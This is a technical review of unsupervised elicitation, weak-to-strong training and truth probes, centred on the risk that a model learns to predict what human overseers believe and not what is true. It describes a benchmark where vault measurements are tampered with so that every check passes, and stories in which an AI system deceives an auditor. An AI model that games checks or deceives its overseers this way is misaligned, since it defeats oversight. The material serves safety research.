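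Success at identifying an author's gender may not carry over to other questions that people can't answer. Much of a model's training text reveals the author's gender through a signature or a mention of a wife or a pregnancy. The model can learn from those cases how men and women tend to write, then apply the pattern to posts without such clues. The right answers are therefore implicit in human writing, although few people could work them out. This kind of learning doesn't help a model detect that a diamond has left the vault when every record shows it is still there.

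The simulator may also have been less prominent in this test than it would be on questions about popular myths. People often repeat those myths in writing, but they seldom write down mistaken guesses about who wrote a blog post, so a model gets little training in predicting such guesses.

Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the blog task, the accuracy of its labels peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. On the assistant replies, it rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They had confirmed their settings with the original team, and other researchers told them of similar trouble. They also found that the base model scored about 75% on the blog task with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original study. A stray space at the end of the original prompts may account for some of the difference.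 If the higher figure is right, the model was already well ahead of the annotators before any search for coherence, and the search could have added only a few points.

### A cheaper way to get the same labels

To find out which parts of ICM were responsible for its results, Shrivastava and colleagues built simpler methods from its components. The most useful was *bootstrapped few-shot* labeling. The model first labels some claims without any examples. Eight of those claims, four labeled True and four False, then serve as examples in a prompt for labeling a new batch. Claims from that batch, with their labels, become the examples in a longer prompt, which holds up to 128. The method has no score to maximize and no step for rejecting labels, so mistakes remain unless a later round happens to fix them.

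Bootstrapping is much faster than ICM. Every step of ICM recomputes the probability of every label so far, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours on four high-end chips to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

A base model does worse with no examples than with many correctly labeled ones. Bootstrapping combined with the consistency rules closed 83–100% of that gap, depending on the data set, while examples with random labels closed 53–93%. Random labels carry no information about which claims are true, so most of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of question it is being asked. The model then applies whatever concept the examples suggest.

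Both ICM and bootstrapping depend on the model connecting the task with the right concept. That is why ICM did no better than guessing on the poems about the sun. A prominent but wrong concept would be more dangerous because the labels would look consistent.

### Popular opinion is predictable too

A simple example has four claims, which are that cats are mammals, Paris is the capital of Italy, bats are blind, and the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The last two are myths. Suppose the model recognizes the pattern in whatever labels it is given, and assigns a probability of 90% to a label that fits the pattern and 10% to one that doesn't.

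| Labels | Cats | Paris | Bats | Great Wall | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | True | False | False | False | −0.4 |
| What a believer in the myths would say | True | False | True | True | −0.4 |
| A mixture | True | False | True | False | −4.8 |

ICM rejects the mixture because the label on each myth leads the model to predict the opposite label on the other. It scores the first two rows equally, since they are equally predictable and free of contradictions. With a real model, ICM would favor the more salient pattern, meaning the one the model recognizes more readily from a handful of examples.

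Real human opinions are predictable enough for ICM to recover them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgments on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Its creators describe it as a record of what the participants thought. ICM's labels matched those judgments at least 81% of the time on all four models tested. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of moral reasoning in base models. It also shows that ICM can return what people would say, since the benchmark's correct answers are people's judgments. The benchmark has no separate facts that could conflict with those judgments, so the result doesn't show whether ICM's labels would match fact or opinion when the two differ.

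*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like this work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set. ICM uses a close variant. The most probable set may not contain the most probable answer to each question. In the paper's example, 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% dip fries in ketchup, but only 17.5% do both. Another 30% use mayonnaise for everything, so "mayonnaise, mayonnaise" is the most coherent pair of answers, even though mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup is more popular on fries. In the same way, a set of true answers could be the most probable set even if a myth were the more likely answer to some of the questions.

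A set of common beliefs could also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a coherence search would settle on something like a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned many facts, which lowers the score of false belief systems, and that models with stronger reasoning will notice subtler contradictions. They add that the guarantee holds only if the true set of answers is more probable under the pretrained model than a typical set drawn from it. Otherwise the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

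That condition is too weak to exclude a human simulator. A search for the most coherent set could still return common beliefs, even if the true set is much more coherent than average. The theory also measures accuracy as agreement with the process that generated the data. If people wrote the data, a perfect simulator of those people counts as perfectly accurate, even where they are all mistaken.

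One of their experiments hints at how such a search can pull a model's answers toward the voice of one character. Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote its answers to 12 science questions and 4 emotional ones over 2,048 rounds, each time with its other answers in view. The science answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones, until the answer about photosynthesis began to read like a spiritual reflection. The researchers chose the setup where the effect was clearest, and they measured style rather than correctness. A shift in style doesn't prove that beliefs would shift too.

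### When something else is more prominent

Canavan and colleagues put methods of this kind through a series of stress tests in February 2026. They used bootstrapped few-shot instead of ICM itself, since it gives labels of similar accuracy at far lower cost. It competed with several other methods:

| Method | How it scores a claim | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" | None |
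| Few-shot prompt with random labels | The same, after some examples | Random ones |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | The same, after examples the model labeled | The model's own |
| Random probe | Uses a random direction in the activations | None |
| Contrast-consistent search | Uses the most consistent and confident direction | None |
| Principal component analysis | Uses the direction of greatest variance between paired texts | None |
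| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from easy claims | Which of two numbers is larger |

Prompts and probes that used correct labels for the task itself served as an upper limit. The unsupervised probes also benefited from the correct answers, which the researchers used to decide which end of each direction meant "true."

The first test, on Llama 3.1 8B, used the marked solutions to math problems. In one version, the prompt quoted a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy in this version, and much less when the mark was punctuation or tense. The clustering method that Laurito and colleagues developed for such distractions did not noticeably help with the professor.

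The methods' behavior was arguably reasonable. A professor's answer is usually evidence, and without labels a method could not learn from the data that this professor was picking at random. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model changing its own estimate, in which case a direct translator would have made the same mistake.

Two further tests used distractions that occur naturally. One used statements by politicians and others from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and chosen so that the two labels were unrelated. Every method's answers followed political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, all the methods except some of the ensembles described below still followed political leaning more closely than the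 facts.

An 8-billion-parameter model that answers without first working through the question may be unable to tell whether many of these statements are true. The methods might then follow political leaning because truth isn't available as an alternative. That explanation doesn't fit the other test, on comments from news sites. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, which a model can tell from the comment itself. Yet for almost every method, with bootstrapped few-shot the exception, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. So a clearly worded prompt is often not enough to make a method pick the intended concept over a competing one.

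*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers two other challenges. After training almost entirely on safe computer commands, most methods did poorly at spotting malicious ones. They were also often as confident about political value judgments as about math, and bootstrapped few-shot came to label every politically liberal answer correct.

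### Two partial remedies

If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, the truth may be the second or tenth most prominent. The first remedy is therefore an *ensemble* of 128 or 256 probes, which use either random directions or the leading principal components. Consensus, one way to combine them, adds the probes one at a time. If a probe's answers differ from the ensemble's on more than half of the examples, they are reversed so that the probes don't cancel out. This can work if the errors of different probes are unrelated, but if many probes pick up the same prominent feature, combining them strengthens it.

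The second remedy adds labels from an easy task. One method trains a probe with both the contrast-consistent search loss on the hard, unlabeled questions and a supervised loss on labeled statements about numbers. Another uses the easy labels to weight the probes in an ensemble. Each probe's weight grows exponentially with its AUC on the easy statements, so a probe with an AUC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at chance.

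Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles of principal components followed the facts on the PolitiFact statements but toxicity on the news comments. Other combinations helped in some cases.

A more basic weakness of easy labels is that they can't be used to distinguish a probe for truth from a human simulator, which is a probe for "what people would say." Both get number comparisons right, so both receive the same weight. Easy labels do help rule out a probe for political leaning, which is useless for comparing numbers.

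### Failures that nobody sees

Methods without labels are most useful where nobody knows the answers, so a wrong result may look just like a right one. Canavan and colleagues give the example of searching for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method that passed every standard benchmark could miss such cases until something went badly wrong.

ICM's own score can't be used to detect this either, because a set of popular misconceptions would also score highly. Attempts to reproduce ICM ran into a similar difficulty. Shrivastava and colleagues could see the accuracy of the labels on the assistant replies fall from 75% to 46% only because they had the answers. They would have needed those answers to stop the search at its peak, but ICM is meant to work without them. People spot-checking the labels would catch such a collapse, but they would not catch a human simulator.

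The stress tests leave out methods that fine-tune the model, models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, and consistency checks richer than a statement and its negation. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, and the salience tests used only an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Some of the data sets are artificial. As in the experiments on contrast-consistent search, none of the distractions was a widely held belief that the model has reason to reject.

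A researcher who supervised follow-up work on ICM made a similar point in the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had come to doubt that mutual predictability contributes much to ICM's results, and wanted to see how well such methods work when an AI system knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

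## Do auxiliary losses in weak-to-strong training favor truth or the supervisor?

Unlike coherence methods, which use no human labels, *weak-to-strong generalization* trains a strong model on a supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and researchers measure how far the model can surpass that supervisor. They can also add an *auxiliary loss*, an extra term in the training objective that gives the model some freedom to disagree with the labels. The best-known one, from the 2023 OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, strengthens the model's confidence in its own answers. Whether it favors the truth depends on what those answers are before the loss takes effect.

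### A small model in place of the human

The OpenAI researchers wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model that knows more than they do. They had no such model, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisors. All their language models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

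They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a data set, then had it label the other half. A larger model, the *student*, trained on these weak labels. For comparison, they also trained the student on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. They scored the result by *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

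"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes a side experiment on image recognition. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. The student was a linear probe on a newer network called DINO. It classified 74.9% correctly when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 42%. A student that copied AlexNet perfectly would have had a PGR of zero.

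These were the main results with language models:

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and judging sentiment | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | The auxiliary confidence loss |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each on labels from the one before |
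| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Fine-tuning on the replies first, without labels |

The "correct" labels in most of these tasks are human judgments. On the chatbot task, the correct answer is by definition the reply that a person preferred. A model that perfectly simulated the people who wrote the answer keys would have a PGR of about 100%. The experiment therefore tests whether a student copies a small model's mistakes, which is similar but not identical to copying a human's mistakes.

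### The confidence loss

Plain training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, so with unlimited data it should end up copying the supervisor. The researchers wanted the student to learn what the supervisor was trying to do without learning its mistakes. Their loss for each example was

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is "yes," and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, which extends the −ln p loss to labels that are probabilities. *Hardening* the student's probability turns it into a definite answer, f̂_t(x), which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise.

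The researchers set the threshold separately for each batch of 32 examples, so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "yes." If the student gave every question a probability of "yes" between 0.6 and 0.9, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would count every answer as "yes," while the moving threshold would count only the more probable half. This works because the researchers knew that about half of the correct answers were "yes." The moving threshold made little difference on most tasks but helped a lot on a few.

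The weight α starts at zero, so the student learns only from the weak labels at first. The weight then rises steadily to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students, over the first fifth of training.

With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, it did slightly worse than plain training, and it didn't help much when the supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on tasks where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The moving threshold is practical only for questions with a few possible answers, which rules out tasks such as writing an essay.

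Later tests on much smaller models found small effects, as the 2023 results would suggest. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement on GPT-2 models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), the loss raised a student's accuracy from 93.88% to 94.51% in one pairing of GPT-2 models and lowered it by less than 0.3 points in the other two. That paper also found the loss hard to tune because the results depend on how α rises.

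### What the loss does to one wrong label

The two terms of the loss can be combined into one. The student trains toward a single target:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

In the earlier question about seeing the Great Wall from the Moon, the supervisor believes the myth and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Suppose α is 0.75, the threshold is 0.5, and there are two students, one whose first guess is the truth and one whose first guess is what most people would say.

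| | Student who guesses the truth | Student who guesses what people say |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's probability of "yes" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Student's probability of "yes" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hardened guess | 0 ("no") | 1 ("yes") |
| Target without the confidence loss | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Target with the confidence loss | 0.225 | 0.975 |

The loss keeps the first student from learning the wrong label, since the target is close to its original prediction. For the second student, both terms push toward the same error, and the target is more extreme than the supervisor's label. The loss would preserve this error even with a better supervisor. If that supervisor gave "yes" a probability of only 0.1, the target would be 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.775, and the student would still answer "yes."

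Once α reaches 0.5, the student's hardened guess always determines which side of 50% the target falls on, so the supervisor's labels can reverse that guess mainly during the warm-up. If the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student guesses "no," the target drops below 50% when α passes 0.44, about 12% of the way through training if the maximum α is 0.75. By then the student needs to have learned the task without learning the supervisor's mistakes. If it has learned to predict the supervisor instead, the loss will make it more confident in those predictions.

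The largest students probably started with good guesses on most of the 2023 language tasks. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning as models fine-tuned on correct labels. The right answers were therefore already easy to elicit, and the auxiliary loss could work by preserving what the student knew.

The confidence term in contrast-consistent search has a similar weakness. Canavan and colleagues note the resemblance but left weak-to-strong methods out of their stress tests, so the confidence loss remains largely untested in cases where a prominent feature competes with the truth.

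### How much do students copy?

One way the researchers looked for copying was to track the student's accuracy on the chatbot task during training. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. As accuracy fell, the student was still getting better at predicting the supervisor.

The best moment to stop training can be identified only by using the correct answers. On the language tasks with large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping then, rather than when the student best matched the weak labels, added about 15 points of PGR to plain training. With the confidence loss it added only about 5 points, so the loss had prevented much of the damage from overfitting to the weak labels.

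Another measure is how often the student and supervisor agree. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the student agrees with it on 80. At most 70 of those agreements can be correct, so the student must have made at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. With plain training, agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, on every kind of task. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly by reducing shared mistakes. In a few cases the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels.

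Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy. The researchers suggest that a large pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors from a limited number of examples. That is encouraging if the supervisor is a small language model, but the result might not hold for a supervisor whose errors the student has already learned to predict.

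Training on weak labels can also do harm. On chess puzzles, some large students trained on a very weak supervisor's moves did worse than the same models with no fine-tuning.

The damage may be mostly in the model's answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels makes the right answer easier for a linear probe to detect, and the probe was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. The researchers suggested fine-tuning on weak labels first, then using a simpler method to read out the answer. But they trained the probe on correct labels, and one trained on the supervisor's labels could still learn the supervisor's mistakes.

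### Errors that are easy to predict

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student will outperform the supervisor. In one experiment, the supervisor was a linear probe that could use only the first part of a list of activations from a model reading science questions, and the student was a probe that could use the whole list. The student could therefore reproduce all of the supervisor's answers, and it did little better than the supervisor.

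The next experiment used labels with the same accuracy, made by flipping correct ones at random. The student couldn't predict which labels were wrong, and it became much more accurate than the labels. When random flips were added to labels from a probe limited to 300 activations, the student recovered roughly the probe's accuracy. It filtered out the random errors and kept the predictable ones, as expected from the theory about imperfect labels.

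They found the same kind of difference in language models. They flipped enough correct labels to match a weak model's error rate, choosing which ones to flip by different rules. One rule mislabeled the longest questions, and students learned that error quickly because length is easy to detect. With random flips, the students' accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

The most relevant test made the supervisor trivially easy to predict. The researchers added a sentence to every question in which the supervisor gave its verdict, "correct" or "incorrect," and asked what the student thought. These were the average results:

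| | PGR on the original questions | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

Almost all of the benefit disappeared. Based on the worked example, this may be because a student can learn the rule "repeat the verdict" in the first few batches, while α is still close to zero. By the time the student's own guess has much weight, that guess is the supervisor's verdict, and the loss reinforces it. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the loss still helped on several tasks.

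A verdict printed in the prompt is an extreme case, because copying a word is easier than simulating a person, which requires working out what they would say. But the result shows that the confidence loss cannot reliably distinguish the student's own opinion from its prediction of the supervisor's.

### Imitation saliency

The OpenAI researchers called this problem *imitation saliency*. Their student models had learned to predict human writing, not the outputs of small language models, so they did not start with a prominent feature for what their supervisor would say. They could still have learned the supervisor's habits during fine-tuning. Future models will have been trained extensively to predict people, who will also be their supervisors. Copying the supervisor may then be the easiest way to fit the labels, so the researchers warned that their scores might be too optimistic.

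In the 2023 tests, people had written the answer keys, so a student that fell back on what an educated person would say was usually right. Skill at simulating people may therefore have raised its PGR. In the SmartVault, where the supervisor is human and people get some questions wrong, the same skill would make the student repeat the supervisor's errors.

The researchers also warned of *pretraining leakage*. The training text probably contained questions much like those in the tests, with good answers, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to elicit. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, since DINO learned from unlabeled images and still recovered 42% of the gap. But DINO also had no practice at predicting AlexNet, so the experiment doesn't reduce the worry about imitation.

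A better test would use human supervisors who make mistakes. The 2023 study suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest models. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) partly did this, using small models and people working under time pressure as unreliable supervisors. But it compared training methods, and people in a hurry make different mistakes from people who lack the knowledge to answer. Mistakes made in a hurry may be close to random, while language models have learned to predict widely shared misconceptions.

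### Similar models gain less

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether a student gains less from a supervisor that resembles it. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 68% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. If they agree on 84% instead, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The full version also uses the models' probabilities.

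Researchers trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the OpenAI language tasks with the confidence loss. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. The more similar the two models were before training, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this came from differences in accuracy, since a student has more to learn from a supervisor that is much more accurate. After the researchers controlled for these differences, the correlation was −0.35, weaker but unlikely to be due to chance.

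Goel and colleagues also separated two sources of improvement by comparing each student with a copy of the same model trained on correct labels. When the supervisor was wrong and this copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have drawn on its own knowledge. When the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it was also learning things from the supervisor that training on correct labels had not brought out.

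The first figure also roughly measures copying. With only two possible answers, a student and supervisor that are both wrong on a question must have given the same answer. So even with the confidence loss, the student repeated about 28% of the supervisor's errors on questions it could have answered correctly with better training.

On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and their supervisors were at 79.2%. After training, the students reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for copies trained on correct labels, which is a PGR of roughly 46%.

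Goel and colleagues found a correlation, and they say that showing a cause would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without harming its abilities, which nobody knows how to do. If similarity is the cause, a model that answers by default as its human supervisor would is the worst case, because it rarely disagrees with the supervisor to begin with. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so replacing the human with another strong AI model might not help either.

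### When theory predicts copying

Mathematical work on weak-to-strong generalization mostly studies simpler learners than language models. Its main finding is that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the others. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for a student that learns a linear function of fixed features, with squared error as the loss. When the student finds the best fit its features allow,

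student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that fits the student's features

where A is the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, worse than its supervisors. The only difference is whether the larger part of their error lies outside what the student can represent.

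This formula implies that a student that predicts people very well would learn a human supervisor's errors, because it has features for human misconceptions. A less capable student would lack those features and treat the same errors as noise. The 2023 finding that larger students copy their supervisors less might therefore reverse when the supervisor is a person.

Other theories attribute the gain to limits on how closely the student fits its labels. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier work assumed that the student could represent more than its supervisor, that it had stronger penalties on its parameters, or that training stopped early. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that stronger penalties on the student can make up for a supervisor whose penalties were too weak. They also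 described a student that learns the easy parts of a task from its supervisor and gets the hard parts from its own pretraining. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that a strong model can correct certain errors even if it overfits, depending on how the two models represent the task. Only the account based on pretraining gives the student access to truths that the supervisor can't teach, and only if the student's features already contain them.

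Gaps in the supervisor's knowledge are harder to overcome than noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows, for linear regression, that a student can filter out its supervisor's random errors, but that what the supervisor can't represent limits how well the student can do. The student then discards information it could have learned, because the labels don't reflect it.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a common kind of systematic error. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor labeling the animals may partly go by the background. They found that the student always improves on its supervisor, given enough labels, if exceptions such as a cow in a desert are equally common in both models' training data. If the proportions differ, the student may not improve even with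 unlimited labels. To address this, they trained the student again on the examples where it was most confident, which helped across ten pairs of models. Like the confidence loss, this relies on the student's confident answers being better than the supervisor's labels. In their theory, those answers are better because the student separates the animal from its background better than the supervisor does.

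Li and Cai also asked whether developers could detect a bad supervisor by studying the student and supervisor on unlabeled questions. They constructed two situations in which this evidence is identical, but training on the supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Without some correct labels, any detection procedure will do no better than a coin flip in at least one of the two situations. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to tell them apart, but those labels have to cover the kind of question where the supervisor might be wrong.

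### Methods found by AI agents

The 2023 scores are no longer the best. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better methods. The task was to predict which chat replies people prefer, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with about 800 hours of combined work.

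Several of their methods rely more on the student's own judgments than the confidence loss does. One, with a PGR of 0.93, runs contrast-consistent search on the student's activations and compares the result with the weak labels. It gives an example a large weight in training if the two agree and very little if they disagree. It then adjusts the student so that its answers are more confident and consistent.

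Suppose the supervisor is a person. If the search finds a truth feature, that feature disagrees with the labels only where the person made a mistake, and the method correctly gives those examples almost no weight. If the search finds a simulator feature, it agrees with every label, so the person's mistakes keep their full weight. The method also decides which end of the probe means "yes" by which end agrees with most of the weak labels, and a simulator feature passes that check more easily than a truth feature. So a method that nearly closes the gap with a small-model supervisor could still train a human simulator when the supervisor is a person.

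The results also depended on how good the student's answers were before training. The best method carried over to math and programming problems, but another, which relied heavily on those answers, worked on math and failed on code, where the answers were much weaker. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found the right way to elicit those preferences.

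*Trust Functions* (2026) instead describes a method that uses the supervisor's internal activations to learn which of its labels to trust. Because this method doesn't rely on the student's opinion, it would matter less if the student simulated its supervisor. But developers need to be able to read the supervisor's activations, which they can't do when the supervisor is a person.

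## What does a probe trained on easy true and false statements learn?

Developers can read the strong model's activations, though not a human supervisor's. They also have plenty of statements whose truth or falsehood nobody disputes, such as "The city of Paris is in France." A supervised truth probe is a linear probe trained on the model's activations for such statements, some true and some false. Developers hope it will still separate true from false where people no longer can. This would be easy-to-hard generalization with a probe instead of a fine-tuned model.

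### Two features and one set of labels

The simplest way to train such a probe is the *difference of means*. Researchers average the activations of the true statements, subtract the average for the false ones, and use the result as the probe's weights:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

A statement's score is θ · φ, and if the data are centered on zero, the probe classifies statements with positive scores as true. *Logistic regression* instead starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to lower the −ln p loss. These adjustments depend mostly on the statements it still gets wrong, whereas a difference of means counts every statement equally.

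As the earlier example of a falsehood that people accept showed, such a probe follows opinion if opinion is the more prominent feature. Another example with invented numbers shows what would have to change for the probe to stop following opinion. Suppose a model has a truth feature of strength 1, with true statements at +1 and false ones at −1, and a simulator feature of strength 3, with statements that people accept at +3 and those they reject at −3. The two features agree on easy statements, so the difference of means points along (1, 3).

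A true statement that people reject sits at (1, −3) and scores 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8. If truth had strength 3 and the simulator feature strength 1, the probe would be (3, 1), the statement would sit at (3, −1), and the score would be +8. The training labels are the same in both cases, and only the salience of the two features differs. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) raises the same worry about real probes, which might detect how common a belief is if that correlates with truth in the data.

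More easy statements would change nothing, but conflict cases would, meaning statements on which the truth and human opinion differ. Suppose a share q of the training statements are conflict cases with correct labels. At the original strengths, the probe becomes (1, 3(1 − 2q)), and the true statement that people reject scores 1 − 9(1 − 2q):

| Share of conflict cases | Probe | Score of a true statement that people reject |
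|---|---|---|
| 0% | (1, 3) | −8 |
| 25% | (1, 1.5) | −3.5 |
| 40% | (1, 0.6) | −0.8 |
| 45% | (1, 0.3) | +0.1 |

The score turns positive only when q exceeds 4/9, so almost half of the training set would have to contradict human opinion. Logistic regression can work with far fewer such statements. In this noise-free example, one true statement that people reject and one false statement that they accept are enough in principle, because the loss stays high until the weight on truth is more than three times the weight on opinion. With noisy activations or a strong penalty on large weights, logistic regression would need more of them.

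Either way, someone has to label the conflict cases correctly. Experts can do that for myths they know are false, but a probe trained on their labels could still simulate the experts.

### Alice and Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) tests whether a probe can recover what a model knows when its answers are wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob." For example, in addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high, so the expected answer to 22 + 59 is 91.

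The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored the probes with an adapted version of performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0% meant doing as badly as a probe trained to copy Bob and 100% meant doing as well as a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best probe, which used logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap.

A harder test combined both kinds of transfer. The probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to answer the hardest quarter of Bob's:

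| Probe | PGR on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search, on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, on all the questions | 15% |

The best probe had an AUC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The last row is surprising because contrast-consistent search was supposed to have the advantage of training on hard questions without labels.

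Mallen and colleagues point out that in Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could learn either. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on Alice's questions, a rule that requires no knowledge of Bob. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) suggests why the choice of layer matters. It trained some probes to read whether a model knows that a math problem is solvable and others to read whether the model will say so. In every model tested, what the model would say was easier to read than what it knew.

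A probe can more easily avoid Bob's errors than a misconception most people share. Alice and Bob disagreed about many of the training questions, and the labels always matched Alice's correct answers, so a probe that followed Bob's rule would have failed in training. With a shared misconception, the person writing the labels holds the belief too, so the labels match the simulator's answers.

Bob's errors are also probably much less prominent inside the model than popular beliefs are. They came from a short round of fine-tuning and apply only when his name appears in the prompt. Popular beliefs appear throughout a model's training text, and no single word switches them off. In the question set closest to a mistake that people really make, Bob believed that the largest city in a region is its capital. This set was almost useless as a test because the models barely learned the error. The floor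 was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, which left hardly any gap to recover.

### A SmartVault in Python

The closest experimental copy of the SmartVault is a set of short Python programs, generated from templates, in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In each program, a vault starts out holding a diamond, a "protector" and a "robber" each act on the vault, and the code then takes three measurements. It checks whether the shiniest item is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest item is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond." In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the shininess and description checks so that they always pass.

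The researchers built 5,000 trusted programs from simple actions that never produce misleading measurements. Another 20,000 untrusted programs included more complicated actions, and 10% of these were fakes, where all three checks passed but the diamond was gone. They trained a small code model to predict the measurements, which makes it a predictor in the 2021 sense. Its activations must contain a prominent feature for "all checks will pass," because it was trained to predict this. This feature corresponds to the simulator feature, since an overseer who sees only the measurements would believe them. A method is tested on whether it gives programs with a real diamond higher scores than fakes.

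In the trusted programs, "the diamond is safe" and "all checks pass" always agree, so a probe trained on them has the same problem as in the two-feature example. The problem was clearest in another of the benchmark's data sets, a collection of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target. In some stories, the system plans to deceive the auditor instead of earning the money. Probes trained on the trusted stories had an AUC significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rate the frauds above the honest successes.

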